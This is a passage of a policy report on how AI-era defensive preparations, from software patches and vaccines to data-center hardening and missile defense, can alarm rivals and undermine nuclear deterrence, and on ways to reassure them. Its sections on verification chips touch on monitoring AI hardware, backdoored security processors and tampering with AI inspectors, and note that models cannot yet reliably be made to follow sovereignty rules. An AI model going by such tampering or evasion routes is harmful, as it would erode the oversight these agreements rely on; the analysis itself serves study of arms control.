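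Inspections do not always reassure a rival. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons program, toured American sites in 1991 and later said the visit convinced him that the Americans had no offensive program. Officials in Moscow were less willing to accept that. Since 2022 Russia has accused the United States of weapons work at public-health laboratories in Ukraine, which Washington denies. A rival can accuse even an ordinary disease laboratory of weapons work if it finds the accusation useful.

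### Which defenses are easiest to mistake for offense?

A defense is harder to mistake for offense if the same work would not help an attacker and if outsiders can check how its owner uses it. The table ranks the main kinds of defense by these two criteria, from least to most ambiguous. It includes spying on a rival's networks, which governments often justify as protection.

| Measure | Would the same work help an attacker? | What can an outsider check? |
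|---|---|---|
| Backups, software updates and running waterworks by hand | Hardly | Public guidance and drills |
| Vaccine stockpiles, outbreak detection and DNA screening | Hardly | Purchases, health data and published rules |
| Plans to isolate vital services | Yes, if carried out just before an attack | Drills, and the moment when operators disconnect |
| Guarding data centers and model weights | The guards would not, but the AI might | Buildings, but not what the AI inside can do |
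| Research on dangerous pathogens | Yes | Published results and whatever visits the owner allows |
| Finding flaws with a restricted AI model | Yes, immediately | Published repairs, but not the flaws somebody keeps |
| Breaking into a rival's networks to get warning | Yes, immediately | Only the intrusions that the rival catches |

This report ranks flaw-finding as more ambiguous than pathogen research, though the order is debatable. A flaw-finding program leaves a trail of public repairs, which is more evidence of defensive intent than most pathogen laboratories can offer. But a government that wanted a biological weapon would still have to produce and deliver it, and might infect its own people, whereas a hacker could use a good flaw the same day against a chosen target.

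Even a rival that correctly recognizes a defense may still object to losing a means of attack.

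## Could AI-built defenses weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent?

A rival would want to keep its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons more than any other means of attack. If AI helped a country find the rival's hidden missiles and build cheap interceptors, ordinary protection for its people could become the last thing it needed to escape retaliation, as Cold War critics of shelters feared.

Recent technical assessments mostly conclude that AI will not soon allow a state to escape a rival's nuclear deterrent. Some analysts think a very large lead in AI might, and a worried rival may act before it is clear who is right.

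### What would it take to escape retaliation?

To attack a nuclear rival and avoid ruin, a country would have to do several difficult things almost at once. It would have to destroy the rival's missile silos, whose locations it probably knows, and its submarines and truck-mounted missiles, which it would probably have to find first. It could also try to disable the command systems that carry the order to retaliate. It would then have to intercept any missiles that survived and limit the harm from those that got through.

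*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds two more requirements. The attacker must prevent the rival from launching its missiles while the attack is on its way, and the attacker's leaders must overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Success at one step makes the next one easier. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that missile defenses need only deal with what a first strike has missed. Shelters, medical stockpiles and backup power come last. They can reduce deaths and recovery time, but not the number of warheads that arrive.

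Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has 300 warheads for retaliation. A first strike destroys 90% of them, leaving 30, and interceptors stop 80% of those, so 6 get through. The table shows how the result changes if either step is slightly less effective.

| Share destroyed by the first strike | Warheads left | Share intercepted | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 80% | 6 |
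| 85% | 45 | 80% | 9 |
| 90% | 30 | 70% | 9 |
| 85% | 45 | 70% | 13 or 14 |

A first strike that destroys 85% of a rival's warheads instead of 90% lets 50% more warheads reach their targets. Stopping every warhead is even harder. If each of the 30 surviving warheads has an independent 20% chance of getting through, six will get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all is about 1 in 800. To have even odds of stopping all 30, the defense would need a nearly 98% chance of stopping each one.

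Averages also don't show the risk of missing a whole submarine. If the 300 warheads were split evenly among five submarines, and the attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each one, an average of 30 warheads would survive. But there would be a 41% chance that at least one submarine escaped. Each submarine that escaped would have 60 warheads, and about 12 of those would get past the interceptors.

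Existing American interceptors could not stop 80%. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's argument, gives the accuracy of each of the 44 interceptors as 55%. They would stop only about 20 of the 30 warheads left after the first strike, even if the rival used no decoys.

### Why the last six matter

Shelters save the most lives in a large attack, but they are more likely to change a government's decision when only a few warheads can get through. Suppose each warhead would kill 500,000 people in an unprepared city, and that shelters and medical care would cut deaths by two-thirds. If 300 warheads arrived, deaths would fall from 150 million to 50 million, which would still deter almost any government. If 6 arrived, deaths would fall from 3 million to 1 million, and a leader who expected to lose a major war anyway might accept that.

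Strategists have long disagreed about whether such differences matter. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the dispute in a March 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Most academics think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves little, because the other 10% would still be devastating. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, think there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Like Kahn, they also think limiting damage makes American threats more believable.

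Winter-Levy says that how much damage a country would accept is a political question that technology cannot settle. A cautious Chinese planner therefore cannot assume that six warheads would deter every future American president. Shelters add to that doubt only if the United States also seems able to reduce 300 warheads to a handful, because a shelter program alone would leave China's threat almost intact.

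AI might also change which losses would deter a government. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that a country run largely by AI could spread its computers out and restore damaged systems from backups, so it might recover from destruction that a human society could not survive. The essay's author replied that automation could tempt leaders to care less about civilians once the economy no longer depended on them. This is speculative, but in such a country, protected data centers could weaken the threat of retaliation even if they saved no lives.

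### Could AI find the submarines?

Submarines are the biggest obstacle to a successful first strike. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could help find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, without ever having rehearsed the attack. Any submarine it missed could retaliate with as many as 200 warheads.

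*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines technologies that might expose missile submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites. Sanchez found that only AI analysis of the sounds picked up by passive sonar could improve detection. He expects that improvement to be gradual and thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

New sensors may even help the country that is hiding its submarines. Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) notes that Russian and Chinese missile submarines are easier to detect than American ones, so they stay near home, where aircraft, ships and mines can protect them. A country can install and maintain sensors much more easily there than in enemy waters. Stefanick therefore expects protection to improve faster than the threat, and missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

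China's "Transparent Ocean" program shows how hard it can be to tell the two uses apart. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that China wants to link sensors on the seabed, at sea, in the air and in space, and use AI to combine their data. He called the program a clear threat to American undersea superiority over time, but said it was still in research and prototyping and that AI was unlikely to make the oceans transparent. A network in the South China Sea could help China hunt American attack submarines and protect its own missile submarines. It would be much less useful against American missile submarines, which can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean.

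Asia Times relays a more dramatic prediction, that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, and mentions Chinese articles claiming that an AI system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. It also cites two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British research center, who noted that such a system would need many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the sounds and other traces of its target submarines.

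From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale writes that the Navy could follow almost all of the Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s, but Winter-Levy says that its tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. Submarines can evidently become vulnerable for a time, but the Navy's advantage did not free the United States from the threat of Soviet retaliation.

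### Mobile missiles and command systems

AI has more promise for finding missiles on trucks, because satellites already collect more images than human analysts can study. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argues that advanced technology is making the United States and others better able to attack these missiles. MacDonald, in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, thinks such warnings assume the missiles' owners will operate them badly. He finds that simple changes in how crews operate can keep the missiles safe today, and that better equipment could protect them into the near future.

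Some of the defenses are cheap. Lalwani mentions covering roads with netting and building decoy trucks, which a country could do without matching its rival's AI. AI can also improve the decoys. Modern War Institute suggests that underwater drones could imitate missile submarines, and that an AI system could insert fake images into an enemy's satellite data. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist, the RAND researcher who wrote *Armageddon Insurance*, calls this use of AI a "fog of war machine".

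Command systems are harder to judge, because outsiders know little about their weaknesses. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted hacking the most plausible way to threaten them. An attacker might at least delay the order to retaliate and gain time to hunt for missiles. But testing its methods on the real networks would risk discovery, and the rival might mistake the test for the start of an attack.

Cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that its forces could retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

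The attacker's leaders would also have to believe that the plan would work. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon, since it might mistake decoys for real weapons. An error could kill millions of people, and nobody could check the system's results without starting the war.

### Could cheap production change the balance?

Pimpale accepts that escaping nuclear retaliation has been impractical, mainly, he thinks, because of cost. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork for military equipment, he thinks a country with a large lead could afford satellites to watch the whole world and enough interceptors to stop the missiles that survived its first strike. He sets his scenario in the mid-2030s and estimates that such a country would need two to five years to build these defenses.

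Pimpale's argument extends the cost comparison that McNamara used against Nike-X. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender loses. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would win. But that is a hundredfold cut, and the article predicts only about a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

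A successful first strike would make the interceptors much more cost-effective. If it destroyed 90% of the rival's missiles, the rival would have to build ten, at a total cost of $10 million, for one to survive. The attacker could stop that one with a single $10 million interceptor, so the two sides would spend the same amount even if AI didn't make interceptors cheaper. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to a tenth, the attacker would spend $1 million for every $10 million its rival spent. This comparison leaves out the cost of the weapons needed to destroy the other nine missiles. It also holds only if the attacker can find those missiles, and cheap interceptors would not help it find hidden submarines.

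The rival's own AI matters just as much, because if both countries cut their costs tenfold, the interceptor still costs ten times as much as the missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore concludes that the United States could probably not escape Chinese retaliation even if it won the AI race. The paper raises more concern about Russia, which has little AI industry of its own, and suggests that countries with small arsenals would be even easier to disarm.

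A defense in space would also need a huge number of interceptors. Pimpale imagines about 100,000. The essay estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600, because most would be out of range at any given time. At that rate, Pimpale's whole constellation could stop about 60 such missiles launched at once from the same area, and fewer if they accelerated faster. That might be enough to stop what remained of an arsenal, but not a full Russian or Chinese attack. A rival could also use nuclear torpedoes or smuggled bombs, which no missile defense would stop.

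Pimpale makes a stronger case that AI could weaken leaders' reluctance to attack. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, and he estimates that a strike on an enemy's nuclear forces might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. A leader might find such an attack easier to justify, even though retaliation would be just as dangerous.

### What if AI improves very quickly?

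The skeptics' case depends on rivals having time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI gives one country an advantage with how fast others adapt. If the advantage comes faster, a rival's nuclear forces may be vulnerable until it can hide them better. Lalwani says that a very rapid jump in AI abilities "could really change the calculus".

Some advances would be much easier to notice than others. A rival would see the United States launching thousands of interceptors or placing sensors across the ocean, but it might not notice that an AI system had become much better at analyzing pictures and signals that American agencies already collected. A hidden advance would give the rival no reason to change its routines. But governments that know such advances are possible may also suspect one that has not happened.

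Even a very capable AI system would be limited by how sound travels in water, and armies would need time to test and trust its plans. These limits make it unlikely that a country could suddenly escape retaliation, but that conclusion is less certain if AI can invent new ways to detect submarines. Winter-Levy acknowledges that possibility, and studies of known technologies cannot rule it out.

### Rivals may respond to the prospect alone

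A country can act before it has proof that its deterrent will fail. If governments believe AI could undermine their nuclear forces, Pimpale expects them to build more weapons, plan to launch them sooner and threaten their rivals' satellites, AI companies and chip factories. Gottemoeller (2021), a former American arms control negotiator, argued that widespread sensors and data analysis were making retaliatory forces vulnerable.

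In the earlier example, 6 of the rival's 300 warheads got through. Suppose its leaders want at least 30 to get through. The table shows three ways to do that if the interceptors still stop 80% of what reaches them.

| The rival's response | Warheads it owns | Warheads that survive to be launched | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build more warheads | 1,500 | 150 | 30 |
| Hide its forces better, so that half survive | 300 | 150 | 30 |
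| Launch everything before the attack lands | 300 | 300 | 60 |

Building 1,200 more warheads would take years and probably provoke the other side. Hiding the existing ones better is less provocative and may be cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) note in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that the technologies that might expose mobile forces could also help protect them, by deceiving an enemy and providing better warning and communications.

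Launching on warning is the fastest response and gets the most warheads through, but it is also the most dangerous, because leaders would have only minutes to decide whether an attack was real, and a false alarm could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that countries worried about losing their weapons would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Schelling described the same spiral of false alarms, but here the fear would come from AI.

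Measures that protect a country's ability to retaliate can also make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy's examples are driving missile trucks faster and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. Some governments may automate retaliation. North Korea said in 2022 that its forces would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Modern War Institute says American missile defenses such as Golden Dome could lead other countries to see automation as necessary.

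A country facing defenses can also develop new delivery systems, as Russia did with its nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile. But it can respond without a large build-up. Gottemoeller notes that Britain and France sized their nuclear forces to get past the interceptors around Moscow and never tried to match the whole Russian arsenal. They could size their forces this way because they knew roughly what they had to overcome.

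A government facing rapid advances in AI would know much less about what it had to overcome. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), also published by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that if very advanced AI threatens deterrence, countries will take serious risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, whoever wins the AI race. They could build quieter submarines and better decoys if they had several years of warning, but with only a few months, they might have to resort to putting their existing missiles on higher alert.

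## What could make defensive preparations less alarming?

A country can calm a rival by giving up some of its ability to do harm or by showing that it doesn't intend to use that ability. Giving up the ability works even on a rival that assumes the worst about the country's intentions. Good intentions are harder to show, because a government planning an attack also wants its rival to stay calm and will copy any gesture that requires little sacrifice.

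The value of a gesture therefore depends on how many aggressive governments would make it too. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 50% chance that the United States is aggressive, and 90% of peaceful governments would make a certain gesture. If 80% of aggressive governments would also make it, the gesture lowers the analysts' estimate only to 47%. If 10% of them would, the estimate falls to 10%.

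### Design and timing

The simplest choice is to favor protections that are useless for attack, such as backups and vaccine stockpiles. They give a government's hackers and missiles no new abilities, though they reveal little about its intentions, because an aggressive government would want them too.

The same choice can arise within a single program. Power companies could disconnect from outside networks on government orders, or each could disconnect when it detects an intruder. A national order protects better against an attack that hits everywhere at once, but a government would also give that order just before starting a war. If companies relied on their own alarms, a rival would rarely see them all disconnect unless somebody had attacked them. The rival would still have trouble confirming that the government had no plan for a national order.

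Announcing drills in advance would make disconnection look routine, but an attacker can use routine drills as cover. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before its surprise attack in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final preparations for another exercise.

Building defenses steadily in peacetime also helps. If a government spends about the same on protection in calm years and tense ones, rivals can infer little from its spending about whether it expects a war soon. Outsiders can follow much of the physical work through budgets, contracts and satellite photographs. However, some defenses against AI attack may be needed too soon for a ten-year plan. A power company can replace its equipment gradually, but it has to install an urgent software patch within days. Patches are among the least alarming defenses, while missile interceptors and bunkers for AI projects,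 which are among the most alarming, take years to build.

A small defense reassures a rival only if the defender could not expand it quickly. The ABM Treaty restricted large radars partly because they took years to build, so the other side would have had time to respond to a violation. A promise to fortify only a few data centers might work similarly, but a promise to use an AI model that finds security flaws only for defense would not, because its owner could switch it to planning attacks the same day.

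### Sharing repairs, warnings and medicines

Sharing a defense with a rival can reduce the danger of war even if the rival distrusts the giver, because the defense makes the rival more resilient and so gives it less reason to attack first.

Finished software repairs are the easiest defenses to share. Reagan could only promise to share a missile shield with Gorbachev that did not yet exist, whereas Chinese engineers can read and test the code in a Linux repair. They would need to check it carefully, because hiding a new flaw in a seemingly useful repair takes little effort. But American banks and hospitals install the same code, so a sabotaged repair would expose them too.

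Much of this sharing already happens without diplomacy. In 2026, Chinese versions of Linux received security fixes through the usual open-source channels, and Anthropic's shorter deadlines for publishing flaws should help Chinese users too. The AI models that find flaws were much harder to get than the fixes, even for some allies.

A deliberate offer to speed up repairs could help more, with few drawbacks. In the earlier example, a month's delay left about ten flaws fixed in the United States but still open in China. Cutting the delay to three days would leave about one.

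Sharing unfixed flaws would be riskier than sharing repairs, because under China's reporting rules, a list meant for repair teams could reach Chinese spies. But sharing repairs cannot show that American agencies have kept no flaws for themselves.

A government can check a warning about hackers by searching its own networks, but it may wonder how the sender knew. If American officials warned China that criminals had broken into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might suspect that American hackers had broken in too. Distrust can also lead a government to reject an accurate warning. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. Putin dismissed such Western warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city.

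Medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and antiviral drugs, raise fewer suspicions. If the United States offered China a vaccine, Chinese laboratories could test it before anybody used it. A government planning to spread a disease would not want to protect its target first, so the offer would be fairly strong evidence that the United States had no such plan for that disease, though not for others. Chinese officials might dislike depending on American factories, unless the offer included instructions for making the vaccine in China.

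### Agreements on AI facilities and terrorism

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose an understanding that countries would not fortify AI data centers, but compliance would be only partly verifiable. Satellites could spot a huge excavation, but they could not show how well a company had secured its software or whether it kept a spare copy of its model elsewhere. A company could obey a ban on bunkers and still recover quickly from sabotage. The two governments would also have to agree on how much protection against drones to allow, now that Iran has struck data centers in the Gulf.

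Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse its AI facilities and also to offer China more transparency about its posture. These aims conflict because inspectors cannot visit a facility they do not know about.

An agreement could instead let each country harden its data centers if it allowed the other to check what ran inside them. Inspections would then replace some of the reassurance that each country had drawn from the other's vulnerability. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help with inspections, which might reduce the need to reveal a project's secrets to a rival's experts. But each government would worry that the other had tampered with the AI inspector. If both countries also hardened their facilities at the same pace, neither would gain a sudden advantage from finishing first.

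Cooperation against terrorists requires less trust. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China work together on risks both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Cooperating would be weak evidence of goodwill, because aggressive governments fear terrorists too, but this shared fear would give both countries a reason to do what they agreed to.

Two rival governments could, for example, agree on rules for screening DNA orders and let each other place test orders for dangerous sequences. The tests would show whether commercial suppliers followed the rules, but not what a secret government laboratory was making. The governments would also have to be careful about what they told each other, because a detailed description of a new pathogen that suppliers should watch for could help the other side make it.

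### Could computer chips enforce an agreement?

In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a separate security processor that would be sealed in with an AI chip and monitor what the chip did. The processor could confirm that a data center had followed agreed rules, or prevent the chip from breaking them.

Countries could use such chips to make two kinds of promises. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, no country would get too far ahead in AI. Countries might cap the computing power used to train a model, share their best models or give each other a veto over new ones. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leading country could keep its lead but would not develop weapons that threatened other countries' security, such as highly advanced missile defenses.

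The leading country would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, but a country that is behind has good reason to refuse one. If someone later invents a threatening weapon that the negotiators did not foresee, the weaker country may by then be too far behind to bargain. Aarne and Petrie also think that checking for unforeseen weapons could eventually mean monitoring a country's entire research system.

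Chinese officials would suspect that an American security processor had a backdoor. One solution is to fit two processors, one made by each side, and have the chip lock itself if they disagree. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in every thousand would give them a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device if there were 1,000, but less than 10% if there were only 100. Stealing a powerful model might take just one compromised device, so the plan also relies on supervised factories and other safeguards.

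Even verification chips that worked perfectly could not reveal a secret data center full of ordinary chips. A government might divert some of its chips to such a site and report them missing. The agreement would therefore require countries to track chips from the factory onward. The technology itself could also take several years to develop.

Aarne and Petrie calculate that an agreement could still be stable. In their model, each side values winning the AI race up to 1.5 times as much as keeping the existing balance of power, and breaking the agreement first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning. A 10% risk that an uncontrolled race would end in catastrophe could then be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. A government that thought losing would mean being permanently dominated might care much more about winning, which would make the agreement less stable.

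### Would a promise of restraint hold?

China may worry less about what the United States can do now than about what a future American government would do with a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival, a strategy they call restraint.

A government can make a promise believable by sending a costly signal, an action whose drawbacks would deter a government that did not mean the promise. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

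| Kind of cost | Example | Weakness as a sign of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: paid only if the government breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | The damage to its reputation may be worth less than dominance |
| Sunk: paid now, whatever happens later | Spending heavily to show good faith | An aggressive government would pay too, to avoid being attacked |
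| Installment: paid later, whatever the government does | Funding a safety program for many years | Same as for sunk costs |
| Reducible: paid now but recovered by keeping the promise | Leaving valuable assets with a third party | The assets may be worth less than dominance |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive government has more to gain from keeping the peace until it is dominant. Suppose the United States would lose 40 from a preventive war, and dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would spend up to 40 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would spend up to 140, because it would avoid the war and gain dominance. China would learn nothing from seeing the United States spend an amount that either government would be willing to spend.

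A public commitment can work better because only a government that breaks it is penalized. In Patell and Guest's basic model, both kinds of government make the commitment, so China still cannot tell which it is dealing with. But if the penalty for breaking the commitment is at least as large as the gain from dominance, China doesn't need to know. If dominance is worth 100, an aggressive government gains 70 by breaking its word when the penalty is 30, and nothing when the penalty is 100.

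Few penalties are that large, and many would shrink as the United States became more powerful. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Other governments could normally retaliate later, but a dominant country might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A financial deposit would also become a weaker deterrent, because $1 trillion is about 3% of what the American economy produces in a year but would be only 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times larger.

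Leaders and their aims can also change. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival holds back only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is at most the rival's loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from being dominated. If those losses are 20 and 100, the limit is 20%. Suppose each of the next three American elections has a 10% chance of bringing an aggressive government to power. The chance that at least one does is 27%, so the rival would attack even if it fully trusted the current president. A large enough penalty would restrain the new government too, so this problem is worst when a promise depends mainly on the character of the leaders who made it.

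The United States could raise the penalty for breaking its promise by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke the promise. A dominant United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time. Alternatively, a mechanism could automatically cut the power to important military data centers if it detected an American first strike, though a rival might trigger it with false evidence. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

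Their more practical suggestions are weaker. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, which would make launching one politically harder. The wording would matter, because one earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and was expected to last more than a week. An attack by AI weapons might meet neither condition. AI companies could also train their models to respect other countries' sovereignty, but they cannot yet make models follow such rules reliably, and China would have trouble confirming that nobody had an unrestricted copy.

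Several weak measures together might be enough to reassure a rival that already doubted the United States could become dominant or would abuse its power. The promise might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

### Weapons that can only defend

In his 1980s book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", automated defenses that could not attack. His main example was a space-based system that would detect missile launches, assess whether they looked like a first strike and shoot only at very large groups of missiles. Its owner could not use it to stop another country from launching a satellite. The system might not be able to identify whose missiles it was destroying, and no general would control it from day to day. Drexler compared it to a sea or a mountain range, which obstructs armies on both sides.

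Such a shield could avoid the most dangerous feature of ordinary missile defenses, which is that they work best against the few missiles that survive a first strike. If it fired only at groups of more than 200 missiles, for example, it would try to stop a first strike of 1,000 but let a retaliatory strike of 30 through. But it would also let through an accidental launch or a small North Korean attack, which missile defenses are often built to stop. An attacker might also get around it by launching 199 missiles at a time.

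A rival would have to trust that the shield had these limits. Drexler suggested letting foreign inspectors examine its design, parts and production, or building it together with the Soviet Union. He thought inviting the Soviets to take part would offer some reassurance even if they refused. But after inspectors approved the system, its owner could change the software without their knowing.

Patell and Guest write that a rival would also need to believe that the owner is not secretly building weapons without the limits, that its ordinary weapons are not powerful enough for a first strike on their own, and that nobody can fool the shield. An American commander might feed the shield false signs of an attack to unlock it, or a Chinese attacker might hide a real attack from it. In negotiations, each country would have a reason to argue for rules it secretly knew how to beat.

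Simpler limits may be easier to check. A missile that switched itself off on entering a rival's airspace would need data only on its own location, not on who had started the war. Its owner could still remove the limit if inspectors could not prevent or detect tampering.

Drexler's wider strategy might have undermined the reassurance he wanted to offer. He expected the leading power to gain an overwhelming military advantage for a time, and thought that if the outcome of the arms race was in doubt, it would probably use that advantage to keep opponents from catching up. A Soviet official who read that passage would have had good reason to distrust the shield.

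Drexler returned to the idea in a later essay, *Coercive Cooperation*, arguing that advanced AI could design and mass-produce defensive weapons with strict limits. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* proposes ways for countries to verify such limits without revealing sensitive details. If these methods worked, they would make it much easier to tell defense from offense. But Patell and Guest say the technology for checking what AI systems can do is relatively new, and a rival would need to trust that technology with its survival.

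### Could reassurance backfire?

A rival might exploit another country's restraint. The Soviet Union kept building missiles when the United States slowed down, and China roughly tripled its arsenal while American missile defenses remained small.

*Coercive Cooperation* illustrates how tempting it could be to seek dominance. If both countries cooperate, each gains 95. If only one seeks dominance, it gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek dominance, either could gain 100 or lose 100. Mutual cooperation is much better for both than an arms race with even odds, but each country does better by seeking dominance whatever the other does. Cooperation can therefore last only if each country would notice the other cheating in time to respond.

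Drexler proposes combining pressure with reassurance. A country would keep preparing for an arms race while urging its rival to accept an arrangement that made both safer. He thinks a rival that understood the offer and still refused would be signaling possible hostile intent. That inference is risky, since a peaceful government might refuse simply because it did not trust the inspections.

Some people also object to any concessions to adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to protect the United States, since a preventive war would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They point out that during parts of the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war. This is a good reply if the danger of a preventive war is real, but otherwise the United States could give up an advantage to prevent an attack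 that nobody was planning. Patell and Guest also acknowledge that a rival might use the American ability to make binding promises to press for unreasonable ones.

Reassuring rivals could also delay urgent protection. Suppose postponing a program for a year adds a 5% chance of a terrorist attack that does 10 units of harm, for an expected loss of 0.5. If a nuclear war would do 1,000 units of harm, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of war by more than 0.05 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change, so a cautious official could use this argument to delay almost any program.

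The argument is more useful for deciding which defenses to delay. Hospital backups and software patches protect people from criminals and terrorists right away and barely affect the chance of war, so there is little reason to delay them until a rival approves. Bunkers for AI projects could affect the chance of war much more, and postponing them would barely increase the public's exposure to terrorists.
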